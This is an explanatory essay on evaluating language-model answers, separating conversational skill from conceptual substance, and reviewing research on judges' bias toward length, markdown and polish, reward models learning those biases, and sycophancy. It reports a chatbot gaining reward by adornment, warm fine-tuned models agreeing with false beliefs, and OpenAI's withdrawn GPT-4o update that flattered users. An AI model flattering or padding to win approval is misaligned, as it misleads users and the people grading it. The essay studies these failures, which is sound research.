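# Scoring how well an AI converses separately from what its answer contributes

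## The two qualities and why one score confuses them

People who build or study large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need ways to grade the models' answers. Grading arithmetic or computer code is fairly easy, since someone can check the sum or run the program. Nobody can check an answer about whether people have free will in this way. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments.

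An answer to a conceptual question can be good in two ways. Conversational competence is how well the answer works as a turn in a conversation, which depends on whether it addresses what the person asked, is easy to follow, and suits them in tone and length. Conceptual contribution is what the answer adds to the understanding of the question through distinctions, arguments, objections, counterexamples and their consequences. An answer can have one quality without the other, since a kind and clear reply may add nothing the person did not already know, and a logician's rough note may contain the decisive objection but baffle its reader.

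The data of Cooper and colleagues include a critique that is clear but lacks substance. The team collected 951 critiques of argumentative texts and graded them by hand on several scales from 0 to 1. One of the texts is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave this critique full marks for clarity and 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Another critique opens in almost the same words but correctly places the "ought" in the second premise: if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave that critique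 full marks for strength. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength.

### The copy question

The copy question is "If a machine made a perfect copy of me and destroyed the original, would I survive?" The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a well-known version in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*. He imagines a scanner that records the state of every cell in your brain and body, destroying them as it goes, and a machine on another planet that builds an exact replica, who seems to remember your life. The four answers below are replies to a curious adult who has no training in philosophy and nothing at stake in the answer.

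| | Plain | Adorned |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Suppose the machine leaves the original alive, or makes two copies. Two people then continue your memories and character. They cannot both be you, because two people are not one person. So continuing your psychology is not the same as being you. That raises another question: when you hope to survive, do you need the copy to be you, or is it enough that someone carries on your mental life? | What a wonderful question, and thank you for asking it. It touches something most of us carry quietly through our lives. Suppose, for a moment, that the machine leaves the original alive, or makes two copies. Two people then open their eyes, each continuing your memories and character, each reaching for the same morning coffee. They cannot both be you, because two people are not one person. So continuing your psychology, precious as it is, is not the same as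 being you. And perhaps that raises another question, a gentler one: when you hope to survive, do you need the copy to be you, or is it enough that someone carries on your mental life? |
| Shallow | It depends on what you mean by "you". The copy would have your memories and character, so in one sense you would survive. Your original body would be gone, so in another sense you would not. Philosophers disagree about this, and there is no settled answer. | What a wonderful question, and thank you for asking it. It touches something most of us carry quietly through our lives. Perhaps it depends on what we mean by that small, mysterious word "you". The copy would wake with your memories and character, with every summer and every sorrow in its place, so in one sense you would survive. Yet your original body, the one that carried you this far, would be gone, so in another sense you would not. Philosophers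 have disagreed about this for a very long time, and there is no settled answer. Maybe learning to live beside such a question is part of the journey. |

The deep answers contain one real step, which is an argument that psychological continuity is not enough for identity. Psychological continuity is the philosophers' term for the relation you have to a copy that inherits your memories and character. If the machine spares the original (a variant Parfit also describes) or makes two copies, two people continue your psychology. If continuity were enough for identity, you would be the same person as each of them, so they would be the same person as each other. But they are two people, since they could sit down and talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* makes the argument with a brain whose halves go into two different heads, and derives the contradiction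 that the story contains exactly one person and also at least two.

Someone who replies that the surviving original is obviously you and the copy is an impostor concedes the point, since the impostor then has the continuity without the identity. Philosophers who tie survival to psychology have better replies. Many add that a later person is you only if nobody else continues your psychology at the same time. On this "non-branching" view, the single copy in the original question might still be you if copying is the right sort of causal link, which they disagree about. Oddly, making a second copy would then end your existence, even though it does the first copy no harm. David Lewis and others hold instead that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division.

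Parfit responds by asking why identity should matter. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), he argues that one person cannot be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, so identity cannot be what matters. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which Parfit supports with the case of a halved brain. He thinks that if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other, the resulting person would be him on any plausible view. If they transplanted both halves, his relation to each recipient would in itself be the same as in the single transplant, so nothing he cared about would be missing.

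The deep answers in the table raise this last question but go no further, so they are not brilliant. They are deep compared with the answers beside them, which make the true point that the copy has your memories but not your body, something anyone who thought to ask the question presumably already knew.

Within each row, the claims and their order stay the same. The adorned version adds praise, length and a musing voice. These are style features, meaning properties of the presentation that can change without changing the claims or arguments. Adornment also differs from conversational competence. A warm opening may help one person and grate on another, so it should count in an answer's favour only where it suits the person who asked.

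### How answers get their scores

The judge is the person or system that assigns the score. A human judge may be a paid rater, an expert or an ordinary user. Human reading is slow and costs money, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. They give a language model the question, the answer and some instructions, and it returns a verdict. The instructions for either kind of judge may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and score levels.

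Judges give verdicts in two main ways. In absolute scoring, a judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and many such choices together produce a ranking, much as chess results produce ratings. Judges who compare answers don't have to agree on what a 7 means, but their choices don't show their reasons. A judge might pick the adorned deep answer over the plain shallow one because they followed the argument or because they liked being thanked.

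Such votes also feed the training of chatbots. A developer can use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number $r$. In the usual recipe, training adjusts the network until its numbers predict the votes through

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal numbers predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The formula has no place for the reason behind a vote. If voters tended to choose adorned answers, for whatever reason, $r$ can rise with adornment, and the chatbot can then earn reward by adorning.

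### When style stands in for substance

In measurement theory, a construct is the quality that a score should capture. Confounding occurs when something else varies along with the construct, so that a judge can respond to that other thing and appear to respond to the construct. Suppose a developer tests a judge on 100 pairs of answers to questions like the copy question, and experts have marked the deeper answer in each pair. Good writers tend to be good at both depth and adornment, so in 80 pairs the deeper answer is also the adorned one. The other 20 pairs set a plain deep answer against an adorned shallow one. A judge that always picks the adorned answer, without following any argument, is right on the first 80 pairs and wrong on the 20 that could have revealed the problem. The developer sees 80% agreement with the experts and concludes that the judge can recognise depth.

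Real test sets allow this. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that use only surface form, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They tested them on public data that developers use to check judges and reward models. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, a test for reward models, where guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that the MT-Bench votes largely express a preference about length, but they leave the question open. The answers that voters chose may also have been better in substance. Either way, agreement with those votes is weak evidence that a judge follows arguments.

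Simple precautions against length bias can backfire. To keep reward models from scoring well by favoring longer answers, RewardBench required the preferred answer to be no longer than its rival. Chen and colleagues found that picking the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs in the released data, so the bias had reversed. RM-Bench, which presents every pair at three levels of style, came closest to chance, at 54.7%.

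Careful expert grading does not remove the problem either. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves for their dataset have a recognisable style and are almost always strong, while the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak. They hid the source from the raters for most of the work, but it was often obvious anyway. Even if every grade in the dataset is correct, a judge could score well just by learning to recognise their style.

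A pair of answers is informative when one has the better style and the other has the better substance. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from research ideas, setting a strong idea in plain prose against a weak one presented persuasively. Some of the weak versions kept the persuasive presentation but had their supporting substance removed. Four general-purpose LLM judges gave the stronger idea the higher score in 55.4% of cases on average, but the judges varied widely. Without background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 1%. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that gave every idea the same score would do as badly as one that always preferred the persuasive version. The result is a warning about some judges under one scoring rule and doesn't establish how often LLMs prefer style in general. Asking a judge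 to score style and substance separately is the natural remedy, but it may not be enough, because a good general impression can raise both scores (the halo effect).

### Formal and functional competence

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between language and thought. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) separate formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in real situations. They base this on evidence from the human brain, where one network of areas responds reliably when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues warn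 against inferring that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Their assessments of LLMs cover GPT-4 and earlier systems and are now mostly of historical interest, but the warning applies well to the adorned shallow answer.

However, conversational competence and conceptual contribution, the two qualities that need separate scores, both fall largely on the functional side of their distinction. All four answers to the copy question are formally faultless. Working out what a person wants to know and choosing a tone for them take social reasoning, and the argument about two copies takes logical reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues place both kinds of reasoning under functional competence.

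Another difference is that Mahowald and colleagues describe a speaker's capacities, whereas the scores here describe a piece of text. If a student repeats the two-copies argument from a lecture without understanding it, the reader still gets the argument, so the answer earns its mark for contribution. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines how separate the two competences are inside an LLM, but the scoring of answers doesn't depend on the result.

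### What two good scores would show

Suppose marks run from 1 to 5 and the curious adult who asked the copy question enjoys the adorned manner. A successful pair of scores might look like this.

| Answer | Conversational competence | Conceptual contribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Adorned deep | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Plain shallow | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Adorned shallow | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

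The plain deep answer and the adorned shallow one have the same average, so a single score would make them look equally good. Separate marks show that the first has an argument but could be friendlier, and that the second is pleasant but contributes little on the question. The exact numbers are open to dispute. A judge might reasonably take a point from the deep answers for conversation, since an argument about identity is harder to follow than a remark about memories and bodies. The marks for contribution are less open to dispute, because the two deep answers make the same argument and must get the same mark, as must the two shallow ones. If someone tired and in a hurry asked the copy question instead, the plain answers might well score higher than the adorned ones on conversational competence, but the marks for contribution should stay the same.

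## How length and formatting raise judged quality

The adorned shallow answer to the copy question takes 109 words to make the points that the plain one makes in 46. The extra words are warm and rather solemn, but the added length alone might raise the answer's score, as might headings and bullet points.

### Why longer answers earn marks

Every extra sentence is another chance to say something the judge values. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing the point a judge was looking for, a 5-sentence answer would contain it 41% of the time and a 15-sentence answer 79% of the time. The longer answer may deserve its mark, since it does contain the point. But a writer who doesn't know which point matters can earn the same mark by mentioning many, and loses nothing by doing so unless the judge deducts marks for irrelevance. For example, a reply to the copy question could list souls, brains,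 memories and duplicates, and satisfy a judge who was checking for duplicates, without explaining why a second copy is a problem.

Length also looks like effort, and a reader who can't follow an argument may take that effort as a sign that the writer knows the subject. That may be a fair guess about a long letter from a colleague, but a language model can produce three more paragraphs with very little extra computation.

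A long answer can also look complete, and some prompts for LLM judges list completeness as a criterion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, told their judges that the better answer was the more accurate, complete and reliable one. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried a rubric with five criteria, including completeness. Nobody has a list of everything worth saying about a conceptual question, so a judge rating completeness may go by how much the answer seems to cover.

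A reward model trained on preference votes can learn the voters' bias toward length and formatting. Suppose the longer answer won 70% of the votes in the training data. A model given only the answers' lengths would learn to score the longer one higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a 70% chance of winning. A real reward model takes the whole answer as input and can do better, but it needs enough votes for answers that were better without being longer.

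### Useful additions and filler

Here are two ways to add about 30 words to the plain shallow answer.

> Memory, character and the body all matter to who we are, and different people will weigh them differently.

> But suppose the machine failed to destroy the original. You would still be standing there, and the copy would be someone else. Why would killing you make the copy you?

The first addition is filler because the answer has already mentioned memory, character, the body and disagreement. The second gives the reader a case to think about and an objection to the idea that the copy is you. A judge of conceptual contribution should raise the mark only for the second.

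Some additions help the reader without adding an argument. Comparing the copy to a photocopied letter, for example, might only help a reader picture the case. If so, it should count only towards conversational competence.

Testing judges with filler requires deciding what counts as filler. Soumik asked for expansions that added detail and elaboration but no new facts. That works for a question about the boiling point of water, but it is too loose for the copy question, because the objection above contains no new facts and would count as filler. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues more strictly told the model that did the padding to add no new facts, arguments or conclusions.

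### Padding one answer and cutting another

A judge that picks the longer of two ordinary answers may be responding to its length or to its better content. Soumik separated these with two sets of pairs. For the expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions and then padded each one, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. For the truncation pairs, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. The judge saw both versions of each answer and could choose either or call a tie.

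| What the judge follows | Choice when one answer is padded | Choice when one answer is cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Padded answer | Complete answer |
| Brevity alone | Original answer | Cut answer |
| Quality | Original answer or a tie | Complete answer |

Neither set is enough on its own. A judge that simply prefers the longer answer gets every truncation pair right, and a judge that favors short answers appears to judge quality well on the expansion pairs.

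Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. All of them usually recognised the complete answer, so none simply favours shorter answers. Llama 3.3 70B was right 88% of the time, GPT-4o 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. On the expansion pairs, the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, whereas GPT-4o was close to neutral at -0.04 and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer at -0.12.

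These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, but it assumed that the answer in the first position was always the longer one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the first answer was shorter. Soumik explains that the model's "expansion" sometimes came out shorter than the original. If so, the longer answer in those 16 pairs was the one without padding, and choosing it did not show a preference for filler.

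Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score moved from -0.24 to +0.40, or from a net 12 verdicts against the longer answer to a net 20 in favour. If Soumik did not run the judges again between versions, Gemini must have chosen the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs and favoured it by only 4 in the other 34. By the same arithmetic, Llama favoured the longer answer by 6 in those 34 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude favoured the shorter one by 3, 7 and 22. On that assumption, padding made little difference to most of these judges, and Claude clearly favoured answers without it.

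The sample has only 50 pairs, so each changed verdict can move the score by 0.02 or more. A single model wrote all the padding. The truncation test is also easy, because an answer missing 60% of its text often looks unfinished.

### Formatting

Soumik also made 50 pairs of answers, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The style score is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the prose one, averaged over both orders of presentation, so zero means no overall preference.

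| Judge | Style score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Averaging over both orders mattered. In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first, and every judge scored between 0.76 and 0.92. GPT-4o's fall to 0.10 suggests that it had mostly chosen whichever answer came first. Soumik reports that position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but measured it with identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. A judge could pass that test and still favor the first answer when the two looked different.

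A high style score also doesn't show that formatting would outweigh a real difference in content. The two answers in each pair say the same thing, so a judge that doesn't call a tie can only choose by presentation, and a slight preference is enough to decide the verdict. Most of these judges seldom call ties. In a sample of 400 pairs from MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. Claude called about as many, but the other four judges called only 3% or 4%.

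To test whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers, one of whom wrote the paper, can't represent readers in general, but the gap between them and Gemini is large enough to suggest that Gemini favors markdown more than many readers do.

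The preference also varied by subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions and had no preference for creative writing, while GPT-4o preferred plain prose for both coding and creative writing. Bullet points may well make a technical answer easier to use. A judge could reasonably reward that under conversational competence, but the mark for contribution should not change, because the markdown answer adds no claims to the prose one. None of the 50 questions were about philosophy, so it is unclear whether a judge would treat the copy question more like mathematics or more like creative writing.

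### Changing the judge's instructions

Soumik tried nine strategies for reducing bias, including asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, supplying a rubric, showing the pair in both orders and taking a vote among several models. Asking for reasoning lowered the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but it also made four of the five judges more favorable to longer answers. On the expansion pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from -0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from -0.12 to +0.06. Scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. Soumik suggests that more elaborate instructions may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. No strategy reduced the preference for length in all five judges.

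A judge's agreement with human votes can improve while its bias gets worse, so measuring agreement alone can miss the problem. When Soumik combined reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders, Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark, but its style bias score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

### Padding an answer that is wrong

Soumik's padded answers were as correct as the originals, so a judge that chose one made no serious mistake. Li and colleagues tested whether padding could make a judge prefer an answer that contained an error. They collected 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, each with a known correct answer. GPT-4o wrote a flawed alternative to each correct answer by introducing one error, which might be an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing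 condition. The team then made two more versions of each pair. The polished version has a more formal and authoritative tone at roughly the same length. The padded version lengthens only the flawed answer, to about twice its original length, and keeps the error.

Seven judges chose between the answers. Li and colleagues count a judge as robust on a question only if it picks the correct answer in both the plain pair and the altered one. A judge that is wrong both times therefore fails, even though its verdict didn't change. The table also gives the share of padded pairs on which the judge's verdict changed, whether or not its original verdict was correct.

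| Judge | Correct in plain and polished pairs | Correct in plain and padded pairs | Verdict changed by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 41.4% |

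A polished tone did little to mislead the judges, but padding misled the weaker ones a great deal. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the flawed answer was padded. A fairer test of tone would polish the flawed answer and leave the correct one plain.

Padding can make a judge prefer a worse answer, perhaps because the judge likes longer answers or because it misses the error with twice as much text around it. The second explanation has some support, since the judges that were best at noticing invented facts in general were also the ones seldom fooled by padding (a rank correlation of 0.96, though with only seven judges). The instructions may also have contributed, since they asked for the more complete answer.

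On 245 harder questions, GPT-4o judged both the plain and the padded pair correctly only 20.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had picked these questions because at least one of the seven judges got them wrong, so the low scores partly reflect the selection. The figures for the full set also depend on which model wrote the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them instead of GPT-4o, every judge did worse, by as much as 40 percentage points on invented facts. The team didn't repeat the padding test with Claude's errors.

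The pairs with a missing condition test completeness more subtly than cutting an answer to 40% of its length. The flawed answer lacks a single qualification, such as an exception to a legal rule, but otherwise reads as complete. Most judges picked the correct answer in 92% to 95% of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall, did so in 86%, so a judge that is hard to fool with padding can still overlook what an answer leaves out.

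All of these questions have a correct answer that a judge might know. On the copy question, a judge can't look for a wrong fact and has to notice that an argument is missing. Padding might well distort the judge's scores more there, but these numbers don't measure that.

### An audit that found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) got a very different result in a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three public benchmarks. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no linear relation. On MT-Bench, the correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that developers no longer need to make length bias a prominent part of their checks, at least when judges compare pairs of answers under a standard rubric.

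Four judges appear in all three studies, so the choice of judges doesn't explain the difference. The table shows the audit's correlation, Soumik's score for the longer answer in the expansion pairs, and the share of verdicts that changed when Li and colleagues padded the flawed answer.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict | Score for the longer answer | Verdict changed by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
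| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | -0.04 | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 34.0% |

The three tests measure different things. Soumik and Li and colleagues changed the length of an answer and tried to keep its substance fixed. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, in which length and substance vary together. Suppose the longer answer is more thorough in half of a benchmark's pairs and just rambles in the other half. A judge that follows substance will choose the longer answer half the time, so the correlation between length and the judge's choices will be about zero. Now suppose that one pair in a hundred compares an answer with a padded copy of itself, and the judge chooses the padded copy every time. If the test records only which answer was longer, the correlation rises to about 0.01. A weakness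 that appears only in rare pairs barely changes the correlation for the whole set.

An unbiased judge's choices may still correlate positively with answer length. If the longer answers in a benchmark are better on the whole, a perfect judge will choose them more often. A judge with a correlation of zero might then be undervaluing thorough answers.

The audit's figure is also surprisingly low for this benchmark. Chen and colleagues' surface-form predictors match about two thirds of its human votes, while the audited judges match 79% to 85% of the votes that were not ties. If much of the predictors' accuracy comes from length, judges that agree with people so often should favor longer answers at least slightly. Both results can be true only if the judges disagree with people mostly on pairs where people chose the longer answer.

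Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that length bias is gone. They used a single set of instructions and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models do by default. The very large number of judgments doesn't help much here, because the length figures come only from MT-Bench, which supplied 2,391 pairs.

The audit makes a weaker case that sensitivity to length has fallen over two generations of models. It contrasts its correlations with studies from 2023, which attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. Sensitivity may have fallen, but a correlation and a share of variance are different quantities. The audit's own data can't show a decline either, because its oldest judges date from the spring of 2024 and already had correlations close to zero.

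## How warmth and agreement raise judged quality

People may call an answer warm because it has a kind tone, acknowledges their situation, or agrees with them. Only agreement changes what the answer claims about the question. Suppose someone asks the copy question and adds, "I think I would survive, because the copy would have all my memories. But the idea keeps me awake at night." Each sentence below would make the plain deep answer warmer in a different way.

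| What it adds | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Kind tone | I'm glad to think this through with you. |
| Acknowledgement | A question about your own survival can easily cost you some sleep. |
| Agreement | You're right that you would survive, because the copy would have all your memories. |

Neither the kind sentence nor the acknowledgement helps answer whether the person would survive. The agreeing sentence contradicts the rest of the answer, where the AI argues that having your memories is not enough to be you. If the person had said that memories are not enough, "you're right" would fit the argument, but it still wouldn't change the mark for contribution. Acknowledgement should count only towards conversational competence, and it suits someone who is losing sleep better than someone who is just curious.

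A chatbot can also agree with a user by leaving things out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), chatbots that took the user's side in a personal dispute were less likely than critical chatbots to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A reply to the copy question could likewise leave out the second copy, and a judge checking it for false statements would find none.

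### How people rate agreeable answers

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how people rate sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or flattery. In the first, 804 people each read a dispute from a Reddit forum and imagined being the poster, whom forum users had judged to be in the wrong. Some participants read a reply from GPT-4o that took the poster's side, and others read a version in the same style that took the forum's view. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or opposed them. In both experiments, people rated the agreeing replies 9% higher in quality on average. They also trusted the agreeing model more and were more willing to use it again.

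This doesn't show that people prefer agreement when the substance is the same, because the two kinds of reply reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who thought the agreeing verdict was correct had a good reason to rate that reply higher. In the live experiment, the researchers also told the opposing chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people disliking condemnation.

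A friendly tone made little difference in the one comparison that held content fixed. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, each reply came in two versions with the same content, one machine-like and one in the manner of a close friend. The friendly manner didn't change what people thought about the dispute, and the researchers report no effect on rated quality. They do report that it affected people's willingness to return and their moral trust, which covers whether they found the model truthful, considerate and well-meaning. If their regression took the machine-like opposing reply as its baseline, friendliness raised moral trust by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply opposed the person, and lowered it by 0.22 when the reply agreed.

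Other studies suggest that people dislike criticism more than they enjoy flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of these personas or used its feedback to revise emails. They rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it was instructed to remain respectful. They rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the one without special instructions.

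That may be because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. On one standard test it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the accurate persona and 89.5% for the more sycophantic one. When users kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary model 59.6%. The accurate persona may have received low marks for respect because people who disliked the disagreement also found its manner rude (a halo effect), or because it really was more brusque. We can't tell which from the ratings, since one prompt changed both what the model said and how it said it. With about 50 people per persona, each study could also have missed small differences.

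People can also notice when a reply flatters them too much. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment in which replies to personal and work conflicts ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. Warmth ratings mostly fell too, but rose again for the most extreme replies to personal relationship conflicts. A judge who reacts like these participants would favour mild agreement, which is harder to detect than gushing praise.

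A person may prefer talking to one chatbot over another without thinking that it gives better advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. These reasons concern conversational competence, but a developer who saw only the choices might take them as evidence of better answers.

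### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

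Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It went ahead because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had already noticed a change, so a form that asked them separately about tone and about agreement with mistaken users might have caught the problem.

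The episode is good evidence that a developer can mistake approval for quality, but weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up feedback. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the separate effect of user feedback is unknown. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

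### Training a model to be warm

Warmth may also affect scores by making a model less accurate, which is a separate question from whether judges overrate warmth. If warm models do make more mistakes, a fair judge will give their answers lower marks for substance, and a developer could mistake those marks for a bias against warmth.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models (trained them further on new examples) to reply more warmly. The examples came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The original and warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4%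 and 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average.

In Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user says that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The instructions for rewriting the training responses, which appear in the preprint, included a friendly tone and validation of the user's feelings. They didn't include agreement with the user's beliefs, yet the warm models agreed with false ones more often.

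The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. To test whether any retraining would increase errors similarly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The preprint tested only two models this way, and the journal version added GPT-4o. Both versions report the same average increase of 7.43 points.

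GPT-4o also graded the answers as correct or incorrect. The team compared its grades with human annotations on 470 replies, half of which came from a separate test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Warmth or retraining

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the retraining itself caused most of the drop in accuracy. Old chatbot conversations look very different from exam questions, so training on them might make a model worse at exams whatever the tone. They therefore trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm replies and once with replies in their original tone. The table shows the warm version's accuracy minus the original-tone version's accuracy on three tests that both teams used.

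| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.04 | 0.00 | -0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | -0.04 | +0.03 | -0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The differences average close to zero, although both versions usually did worse than the model before training. So on these tests, warmth did not consistently add to the loss caused by retraining.

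That doesn't overturn the earlier result. The three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were all larger, and they mostly kept their accuracy, so retraining alone can't explain why their warm counterparts lost so much. The cold style may have helped accuracy by teaching the models to be direct. Training those larger models on the unaltered replies would help settle the matter.

The test formats also differed, as Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the misconceptions and the medical questions, which gives a model little room to soothe the user, while Ibrahim and colleagues let their models answer freely.

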